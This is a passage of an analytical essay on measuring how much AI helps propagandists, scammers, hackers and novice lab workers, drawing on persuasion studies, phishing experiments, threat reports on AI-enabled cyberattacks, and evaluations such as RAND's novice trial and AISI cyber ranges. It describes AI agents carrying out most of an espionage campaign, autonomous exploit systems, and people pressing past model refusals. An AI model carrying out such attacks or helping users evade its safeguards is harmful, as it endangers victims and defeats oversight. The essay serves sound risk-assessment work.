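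*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence that AI and people differ in persuasiveness overall. Matching human writers at a much lower price would still greatly change what an operator can afford, so this result alone doesn't show that AI adds little to propaganda.

The cost of reaching people reduces the saving from AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to include that cost, and estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $1,000 would therefore persuade between 13 and 21 people instead of ten. That gain is far smaller than the price of text alone would suggest. The paper also concludes that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies,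 because exposing large numbers of people to them was difficult.

Comparisons between articles leave out conversation, which is expensive for human propagandists because someone has to be present throughout. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

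The researchers made a small open-source model roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people and used it to choose among the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 percentage points to 9. An operator with modest resources could do the same and avoid a company's monitoring, which makes Musser's worry about open models more pressing.

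The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against people who persuade for a living or for sport. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for an average of eight hours' preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

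AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In another experiment, researchers limited the AI to human length and speed and compared it with debaters who had since trained against it. The gap was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. A researcher who had imposed those limits from the start, perhaps to make the contest fair, would have found that AI persuades no better than a well-coached debater. That result would have been precise and correct about the quality of the arguments, but the limits would have removed what made the AI better, and no real operator has to slow a model down.

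Most campaigns want people to act, and attitude change is only a proxy for that. So Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI compete with professional canvassers for donations to Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later. The participants were also volunteers in paid studies, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A covert operation would struggle to get that much attention from strangers, so the results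 are better evidence of AI's ability to influence an audience than of its ability to find one.

### Fraud, where the outcome is money

For scams, the outcomes that matter are how many people lose money and how much they lose, because a scammer doesn't need a large audience or a lasting change of opinion.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam that it called Date Bait, very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, and the conversation then moved to Telegram, where staff wrote some replies and others were automated. A "mentor" pressed each man to make larger and larger payments for "tasks", until the scammers had taken as much as they could and blocked him.

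OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' ChatGPT inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and bringing in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warns that it could not verify these figures. The scammers' reports also gave each target a "kill" value, which was the amount they hoped to extract at the end rather than income they had received.

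Even audited accounts would not show how much of the money came from AI. OpenAI identified the paid ads as a key driver of engagement, and the operation still employed people to find targets, talk to them and supervise the work. Comparing victims per worker and income per worker before and after the scammers adopted AI would be more informative.

Researchers can get closer to such a comparison with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get people to click a link. Spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested 101 people in four groups. Fully automated AI emails and an email by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, while an ordinary phishing email got 12%. An AI email cost about four cents. The researchers also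 did the AI's research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. By click rate alone, AI added nothing to what experts could do, but each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

A much larger experiment did find a difference. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training:

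| Type of email | Number sent | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

A security researcher wrote the 100 hand-personalised emails, which had a much higher click rate than the AI's. But they took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of work per click. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of AI personalisation at about $0.03 an email and the budget for the whole AI campaign at $150, or about 45 cents for each of its 330 clicks. To match that, a person would have to work for under a dollar an hour, which is less than even the worst-paid Russian commenters in Musser's data earned.

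The comparison with generic emails is less reliable because only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to random samples of people who had a public profile, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group. AI personalisation therefore probably raises the click rate by less than the difference between 4% and 10%.

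None of these figures covers what happens after a victim clicks, and a click earns an attacker nothing unless the victim then gives up a password or money. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but this is a projection, because their experiment involved no theft.

A gang with a long list of addresses and few skilled writers would gain a lot from emails that cost three cents each. But a group that wants to get into one company may have only 100 employees to target. At the university's click rates, it could expect about ten clicks with AI and 24 without it, and the extra clicks are well worth a day and a half of somebody's time.

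## Do faster attacks by familiar methods count as uplift?

AI can make familiar attacks cheaper. A personalised phishing email, for example, can cost three cents. Analysts of hacking have often treated such gains as minor because they were looking for new methods. Google (2025) looked for "novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques" and found government-backed hackers mostly using Gemini for troubleshooting, research and writing. On that basis, it concluded in January 2025 that AI was not a game-changer for these hackers.

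The same report compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted. Both are toolkits that package known attack techniques so that users don't have to build them from scratch. Google thought AI gave skilled hackers a similar framework and helped less skilled ones develop tools more quickly. Such a toolkit can make hackers much more productive without adding any new techniques.

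OpenAI applied much the same test in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). It had banned three groups of users who wanted help with hacking. One was Russian-speaking criminals developing malware, another was Korean-language operators, and the third was Chinese-language operators whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI found no new tactics and no "novel offensive capabilities". It concluded that the Chinese-language group mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work it already did, such as writing phishing emails and debugging code. In a separate account of that case, OpenAI listed the likely benefits as fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed.

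In the Russian-speaking case, OpenAI looked for capabilities that the criminals "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". That is a demanding standard, because a model can give real help without revealing anything secret. For example, public instructions may take a beginner months to understand and apply, and a model might cut that to a week.

A faster attack by a familiar method counts as uplift if it lets the attacker reach more victims, or the same victims with less work. Novelty is still worth tracking, because defenders can respond to more attacks of a known kind with more of their existing defences, but a new technique may need a new defence.

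### Capability and throughput

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two benefits that someone looking only for new methods can miss. They call improvements in skill that let more people launch sophisticated attacks "capability uplift", and increases in the scale and speed of attacks "throughput uplift". In the sum for expected harm, throughput uplift raises the number of attempts, while capability uplift can add new attackers or raise attackers' chance of success.

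Suppose a gang extorts money from ten companies a year by a well-known method. With AI, it uses the same method on 30 companies a year, which is throughput uplift. A newcomer who could not have managed the attack alone uses AI to extort another ten the same way, which is capability uplift. The number of victims has risen from ten to 40 a year, but an analyst who compared techniques before and after would find nothing new.

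Real cases can be just as easy to misclassify. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacker with suspected links to China who used Gemini to work on cloud systems and other technology that the hacker did not know well. Google classed this with its January findings, as productivity rather than novel capability. But somebody who can now attack an unfamiliar system may have gained a capability, even if other hackers have had it for years. On the same day, Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that illicit AI tools had lowered the barrier to entry for less sophisticated and poorly resourced attackers, which is capability uplift.

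Rodriguez and colleagues tried to measure AI's capability with 50 new hacking challenges, which they designed after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, solved 12 of the 50 and none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or significantly assist a high-impact one, and that AI at the time instead gave attackers "greater speed, scale, and throughput".

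The test results support the conclusion about capability better than the one about throughput. A count of solved challenges shows which tasks a model can do, but a model that solves only easy ones might still save a hacker hours a day. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also proposed tracking how much time, effort and expertise typical attacks take, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. If a common attack came to require half as much of these, the measure would fall even if the method stayed the same.

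### From productivity to new malware

Google's later reports did find novelty. In November 2025, its Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with new AI features. It had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental programs, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developer had switched off the rewriting function, and the version Google examined could not break into a device or network. Hackers working for the Russian government had already used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and it was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model during a live operation. It used the model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. Malware has long done the same with commands that a programmer wrote in advance, so the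 use of a language model does not show that the hackers stole more than they would have otherwise.

Google had also widened its search. The January report covered hackers' use of Gemini, while the November report also drew on threats beyond Gemini. A study of Gemini users alone would have missed PROMPTSTEAL, which used Qwen. The wider search may explain some of the apparent shift from productivity to novelty.

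The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 is the clearest case of AI helping attackers find something new. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, criminals had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although they still needed a valid username and password. Google had high confidence that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by alerting the software's maker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably also interfered with the exploit. The attack would pass a test of novelty, but it may not have had any victims.

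A few months later, criminals using familiar methods did far more damage. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September 2026 research in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials from other organisations. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. Google said that operations this fast and large usually come from bigger groups with more resources.

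A large enough increase in throughput can also make new kinds of work practical. In May, Google described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Each check was routine, but Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

### A race against patching

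When a software maker issues a patch to close a flaw, the patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. They can then attack machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. How much would it help an attacker to be ready sooner?

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 14 days. The share still open is then:

share still open = 0.5^(days since the patch ÷ 14)

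If 10,000 machines were vulnerable to begin with, an attacker who was ready on day 10 would find about 6,100 of them (61%) still open, and one who was ready on day 2 would find about 9,060 (91%). The faster attacker would have about 49% more possible targets, even if both used the same exploit.

An attacker who found the flaw before anybody had patched it would find all 10,000 machines open. Being ready on day 2 instead of day 10 therefore raises the share of open machines by about 30 percentage points, while having a zero-day raises it by only nine more. By this measure, speed provides most of the advantage of a new discovery. But a zero-day also works against organisations that install every patch within hours, and those may include the most valuable targets.

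The benefit also depends on the attacker's plans. A group that can handle only 100 compromised networks gains little from a choice of 9,060 targets. A group that wants to get into one particular company gains more, because if that company patches at the same rate as the others, the chance that it is still vulnerable rises from 61% to 91%. Real patching is less regular than the formula, since some owners patch immediately and others never do.

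By November 2026, attackers had automated this race. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes exploit_agent, a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and created attacks on computers that had not yet been updated. It could then try those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the operators had successfully attacked. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, identifies the operators as Russian speakers.

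John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". A similar finding had supported the view in January 2025 that AI was not a game-changer, but in November 2026 Google accompanied this one with the statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had also found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

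### Skill and labour in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed data on what individual attackers ask AI to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

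The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues took skill out of the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was no more useful. The least skilled users employed about 16 on average, and the most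 skilled about 20.

Anthropic attributes the weak correlation to AI doing technical work that users once had to do themselves. An attacker used to need considerable expertise to operate inside somebody else's network, but a less skilled person can now ask a model to do it. If that is right, the weak correlation is a sign of capability uplift that a search for new techniques would not detect. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded matched categories already in the catalogue.

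However, everyone in the data used AI, and without similar records of attackers who didn't, we can't tell how closely skill and risk used to go together. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, and they only included accounts with enough detail to analyse. The risk score also measures how concerning a case looks, not how likely an attack is to succeed. It gives particular weight to activities such as lateral movement, so people who used Claude for those activities score high partly because of how the score is defined.

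GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, had the maximum score of 100 in the analysis despite using an ordinary set of techniques. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It connected open-source security tools to Claude so that the model could run them, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues consider this way of linking the stages of an attack novel, though the stages were familiar.

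The campaign is also evidence about how much labour AI can save attackers. In *Zero-Day Zero*, Abbasi (2025) relates from Anthropic's account that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people stepped in only at a few key moments. Suppose an operation like this would take a human team 400 hours. The team would need 80 hours if AI did 80% of the work, and 40 if it did 90%. The same people could then run five to ten times as many operations.

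That is probably an upper estimate of the gain. The share of steps in an attack can differ from the share of working hours, and people may have kept the hardest decisions for themselves. They also had to build the system and check its work. If checking took 40 hours per operation, even the 90% figure would give a fivefold gain instead of a tenfold one. Anthropic had no similar campaign without AI to compare this one with, so the true saving is unknown.

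### Faster defenders and noisy attacks

Defenders have AI too, and the patching example shows how much their speed matters. The share of machines still open depends on how quickly the attacker is ready relative to how quickly owners install the patch:

| Time for owners to patch half the machines | Still open on day 2 | Still open on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 91% | 61% |
| 7 days | 82% | 37% |
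| 2.8 days | 61% | 8% |

An attacker who attacks on day 2 instead of day 10 is five times as fast. If owners also become five times as fast, and patch half the remaining machines every 2.8 days, the attacker finds 61% of machines open, the same as before. If owners become only twice as fast, the attacker finds 82% open. A researcher who timed only attackers would report the same fivefold gain in both cases.

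Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. These could let defenders remove some flaws before attackers find them. But they do less to shorten the delay in this example, which begins when the patch comes out and depends on thousands of owners installing it. AI may also help ordinary people defend themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it for scams. That estimate doesn't measure how much money users saved or scammers stole.

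Defenders are also familiar with these methods. If a company already blocks an attack, repeating it a thousand times may produce a thousand failures. The harm sum overstates the benefit of extra attempts when they all fail for the same reason. Automated attacks can also be easier to notice. Otto reports that the tools Google found in November 2026 gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces, and Matthews adds that some of the AI-generated exploits did not work.

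Using a company's AI can also expose an attacker. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. An attacker who works faster with AI but loses the operation this way may be worse off.

These are good reasons not to treat speed as harm in itself, but they don't justify going back to novelty as the test. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also says that AI has not changed what attacks look like, but it describes "a transformation in how fast and how cheaply they can be operationalized". Whether faster, cheaper attacks cause more harm depends on how many succeed, which analysts could estimate by counting victims and completed operations per attacker.

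AI companies are poorly placed to make those counts because each mainly sees the use of its own models, as with influence operations. OpenAI could not verify what the hackers did elsewhere with ChatGPT's answers, or whether the Chinese-language group carried out its plans to automate more of its phishing with DeepSeek. Google does not believe the criminals with the zero-day used Gemini, so its records of Gemini conversations would probably not have revealed them. A company may also overestimate how much its own model helped, since it can see a request for malware without learning whether the malware worked.

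Investigators who respond to break-ins see the damage but often have to guess whether AI was involved. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by giving people the same hacking task with and without AI and recording who finishes and how long they take, as one trial of novices has done.

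## Did AI help novice hackers complete an attack?

RAND ran that trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to hack practice systems. Some were novices, and the others were "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND randomly assigned about half of them to work with AI and the rest to work without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

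The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people prove they have broken into a system by finding information hidden inside it. The tasks formed three attack chains, each with a series of questions, and covered network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used leading 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot could explain a step or suggest a command, but the participant had to carry it out.

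| Outcome | Difference with AI |
|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | The completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |
| Answering the questions in order | Novices gained most on the first questions |
| Time taken by people who finished | Novices were 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster |

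Many of these differences could be due to chance. Aguirre and colleagues found that the uplift in completing whole attacks was generally not statistically significant, whatever the participants' skill, and neither were the gains in speed.

If the 18-point estimate for novices is right, then out of every 1,000 novices who attempt an attack that hard, 180 more succeed with AI than without it. The relative gain depends on how many would have succeeded anyway. A rise from 5% to 23% would more than quadruple the number of successful novices, while a rise from 60% to 78% would increase it by less than a third.

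A gain that large can fail to reach significance in a trial of this size. If each group had 40 novices, and 40% finished without AI and 58% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 40 percentage points. That would be compatible with no effect and also with AI doubling the completion rate.

### When almost everyone fails

The harder chains produced a floor effect. Nearly everybody in both groups failed them, so a count of successes can't show whether one group came closer to finishing.

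If 1% of people can complete an attack chain without AI and 3% can with it, AI triples the success rate. But with 78 people in each group, we would expect about one to finish without AI and two with it, and chance could easily produce that gap or reverse it. Even if nobody in the control group finished, five people with AI would have to finish for a one-sided test to give a significant result. Yet for criminals who made 10,000 attempts, the same tripling would mean 300 successes instead of 100.

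The failures do rule out a very large effect. If chatbots had raised the completion rate for a hard chain to 30%, about 23 of the 78 people with AI would have finished it, and RAND would almost certainly have noticed. So the trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable most novices to complete these attacks in eight hours.

Measuring progress on individual questions can reveal differences that measuring only completion would miss. Aguirre and colleagues call the gain on the first questions "onboarding". They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping them equally at every step.

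Help with onboarding can make a novice much more likely to complete the whole attack. Suppose a novice must answer five questions in a row, with a 40% chance of answering the first and then a 70% chance on each of the other four. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.7⁴, or about 10%. If AI raises only the first chance, to 80%, the chance of finishing doubles to about 19%. But if only 2% of people can answer the last question, the same help doubles the chance of finishing from about 0.3% to 0.5%, and a trial of 157 people would almost certainly not detect the difference.

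This calculation probably overstates AI's effect a little, because it assumes that people who needed AI to pass the first question then do as well as those who would have passed it unaided. They are likely to be weaker. For the same reason, it is hard to measure AI's help on later questions by comparing only the people who reach them, since the AI group would include more people who had needed help to get that far.

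An eight-hour session may also be too short to show the full value of motivation. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A novice who would otherwise have given up on the first afternoon might keep trying for weeks.

### Timing only the people who finish

RAND's speed figures have a similar problem because they cover only people who completed a challenge. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but AI may affect who completes a challenge, so the people who do may not be comparable across groups.

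Here are five hypothetical novices with an eight-hour limit:

| Novice | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 7 |
| E | 20 | 12 |

AI cuts everybody's time by at least a quarter. Without it, only A and B finish within eight hours, taking five hours on average. With it, C and D finish too, and the average for all four is still five hours. A researcher who timed only the finishers would conclude that AI saved no time, because C and D are slower and bring the average back up.

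If AI did help more novices finish, as the results for the easiest chain suggest, the true speedup may be greater than 2.2 times. But it may be smaller if slow participants with AI gave up more often than slow participants without it, because leaving them out would make AI's effect on speed look larger than it was.

Researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone who started and reporting what share had finished by each hour. In the example, after four hours, one of the five has finished without AI and two have finished with it. After eight hours, two have finished without AI and four with it. The median novice needs six hours with AI and more than eight without it.

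A benchmark from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, may have the same bias. SecurityBrief UK reported that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges, but that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it. Hack The Box found that these teams often got stuck in unproductive loops, which it linked to limited oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools. That may well be right, but the teams could also have spent some of the extra time on challenges they would never have solved without AI.

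The models' refusals may have slowed RAND's participants too. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of that half, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested what novices could do with models whose safeguards were working. This is useful for judging a public chatbot, but it probably understates how much AI would help someone who has a model without safeguards or is good at getting around them. A third group, using the same models with safeguards off, would have shown how much uplift the refusals prevented.

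### The same challenges with an AI agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest with very different results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a Claude model run commands and programs itself. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze.

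The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they could act on the practice systems directly instead of advising a person. The retest can't show which change mattered more. Running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, or giving new participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects.

The tool participants used may explain much of the trial's result. The Chinese group GTG-1002 had connected Claude to hacking tools by November 2025, while RAND's participants were still working with chatbots. The trial may therefore have understated how much AI could help attackers even at the time, although GTG-1002 had far more skill and money than a novice.

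The retest also changed the outcome variable from the share of people who finished to whether the agent finished. It had no novices, no random assignment and no control group, so it was not a second trial. The people supervising Claude Code were researchers who knew the challenges. A novice might struggle to install the tool, stop it too early or fail to notice that it had frozen.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no hacking expertise can now solve all the challenges, provided they can install Claude Code. This is an inference about novices from a test without any, but a rough calculation supports it:

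uplift ≈ share of novices who can run the agent × agent's success rate − success rate without AI

In the original trial, novices without AI had a success rate close to zero on the harder chains. If half of novices could get the agent running, and it then succeeded 90% of the time, the uplift would be about 45 percentage points. Using a control group from an earlier study is risky when the effect is small, because a difference in participants or conditions could explain it. Here the gap is so large that even pessimistic guesses about how many novices could run the agent leave a lot of uplift.

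In one case, a model used progress that a different model had made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Evaluators need to reset the system before each run so that they don't underestimate the time and money a fresh attack would take. Sperisen and colleagues add that real attackers could benefit in the same way when a company has not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

The retest also shows how quickly a finding of little uplift can go out of date. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would almost quadruple in the nine months between August 2025, when the newest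 models in the trial came out, and May 2026, when RAND published the results.

### Agents against a company network

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Code solved RAND's challenges with the 4.6 models, so those challenges were probably much easier than a whole attack on a company.

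By the end of the year, models could attack a much better-defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that simulates a fictional research company, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

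OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

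If completion were the only outcome, the two Astra models would look equally capable. But at their median costs per attack, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra and only 23 with GPT-6 Astra. This is a ceiling effect, in which every run succeeds and further improvement shows only in other measures, such as cost and time.

The difficulty of a test can also change how far apart two models appear. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, compares the same two models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge, so a test made up only of those would have shown no improvement.

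The Zero Energy result needs several qualifications. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines exposed to the outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated one was small and had no cloud services. The 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. More runs would narrow that range but would not show how well the model performs against other networks.

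Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for attacks and responding to them. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would finish before being stopped about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. Two models with the same perfect score would then have very different chances of success, because the faster one gives defenders less time. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests for this reason, and because AI may help defenders too.

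### What can an agent's success rate show about uplift?

Zorz points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But the agent's success rate is a rough minimum for what a person could do with AI, because someone who can start the agent should be able to achieve roughly what it achieves alone, as long as they have the same access and don't interfere. They might do better, since AISI thinks human guidance could improve the results.

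If a test has no human control group, we have to guess what an attacker could have done without AI. A novice would have almost no chance of breaking into a network like Zero Energy unaided, so for novices with access to the same model, nearly all of the agent's success would be uplift. A team of experts that could already get in 95% of the time would raise its completion rate by at most five percentage points.

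AI would mainly save experts money. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. Zero Energy is harder, so it would presumably take an expert longer. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the attack would cost more than $2,000 in wages, at least 12 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. This ratio is very uncertain because the estimate of human time comes from a different network. Timing a few experts on Zero Energy would make it more reliable.

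The results apply most directly to attackers who can get such a model without its safeguards. Someone using the public version could be refused help, as RAND's participants were, and AISI's figures don't measure how much refusals would reduce the uplift.

An agent's success rate is much weaker evidence about uplift when the agent fails. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average. If the steps took equally long and a skilled attacker could do the rest, the model might save them about ten of the estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have helped somebody attack Zero Energy, even though it never succeeded alone.

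## Why did one laboratory trial point in different directions?

A hacking agent can carry out an attack for its user, but in a biology laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand. Active Site, a research nonprofit, designed the trial of 153 novices to find out how much AI helps with that work. In its best-known result, AI made no significant difference to how many people finished. Other outcomes suggest that AI did help with at least some of the work.

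The novices had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Everyone practised using chatbots for four hours before being randomly assigned to a group. One group could then use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the filters cannot explain why AI didn't help more.

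Two couriers collected the participants' samples and shuffled them, so the scientists who graded them didn't know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues also registered their primary outcome, the main measure for judging the trial, before participants began. It was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (the DNA assembly) and virus production. Active Site chose it because anyone who fails one of these tasks cannot make a virus from scratch.

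| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Comparison | When the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), P = 0.759 | Primary outcome, registered before the start |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | P = 0.059 | Secondary outcome, planned |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 | Supporting analysis, planned |
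| Average time to success in cell culture | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | 6 days earlier with AI, P = 0.02 | Exploratory outcome, planned |
| Progress through 22 steps | Ahead at 21 | Ahead at 1 | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task | Exploratory outcome |
| Success at a typical task, pooling all five | | | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Chosen after seeing the results |

"Planned" here means the researchers chose the analysis before they learned who was in which group. The two ranges that end at 2.62 do so by coincidence.

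### Nine people finished

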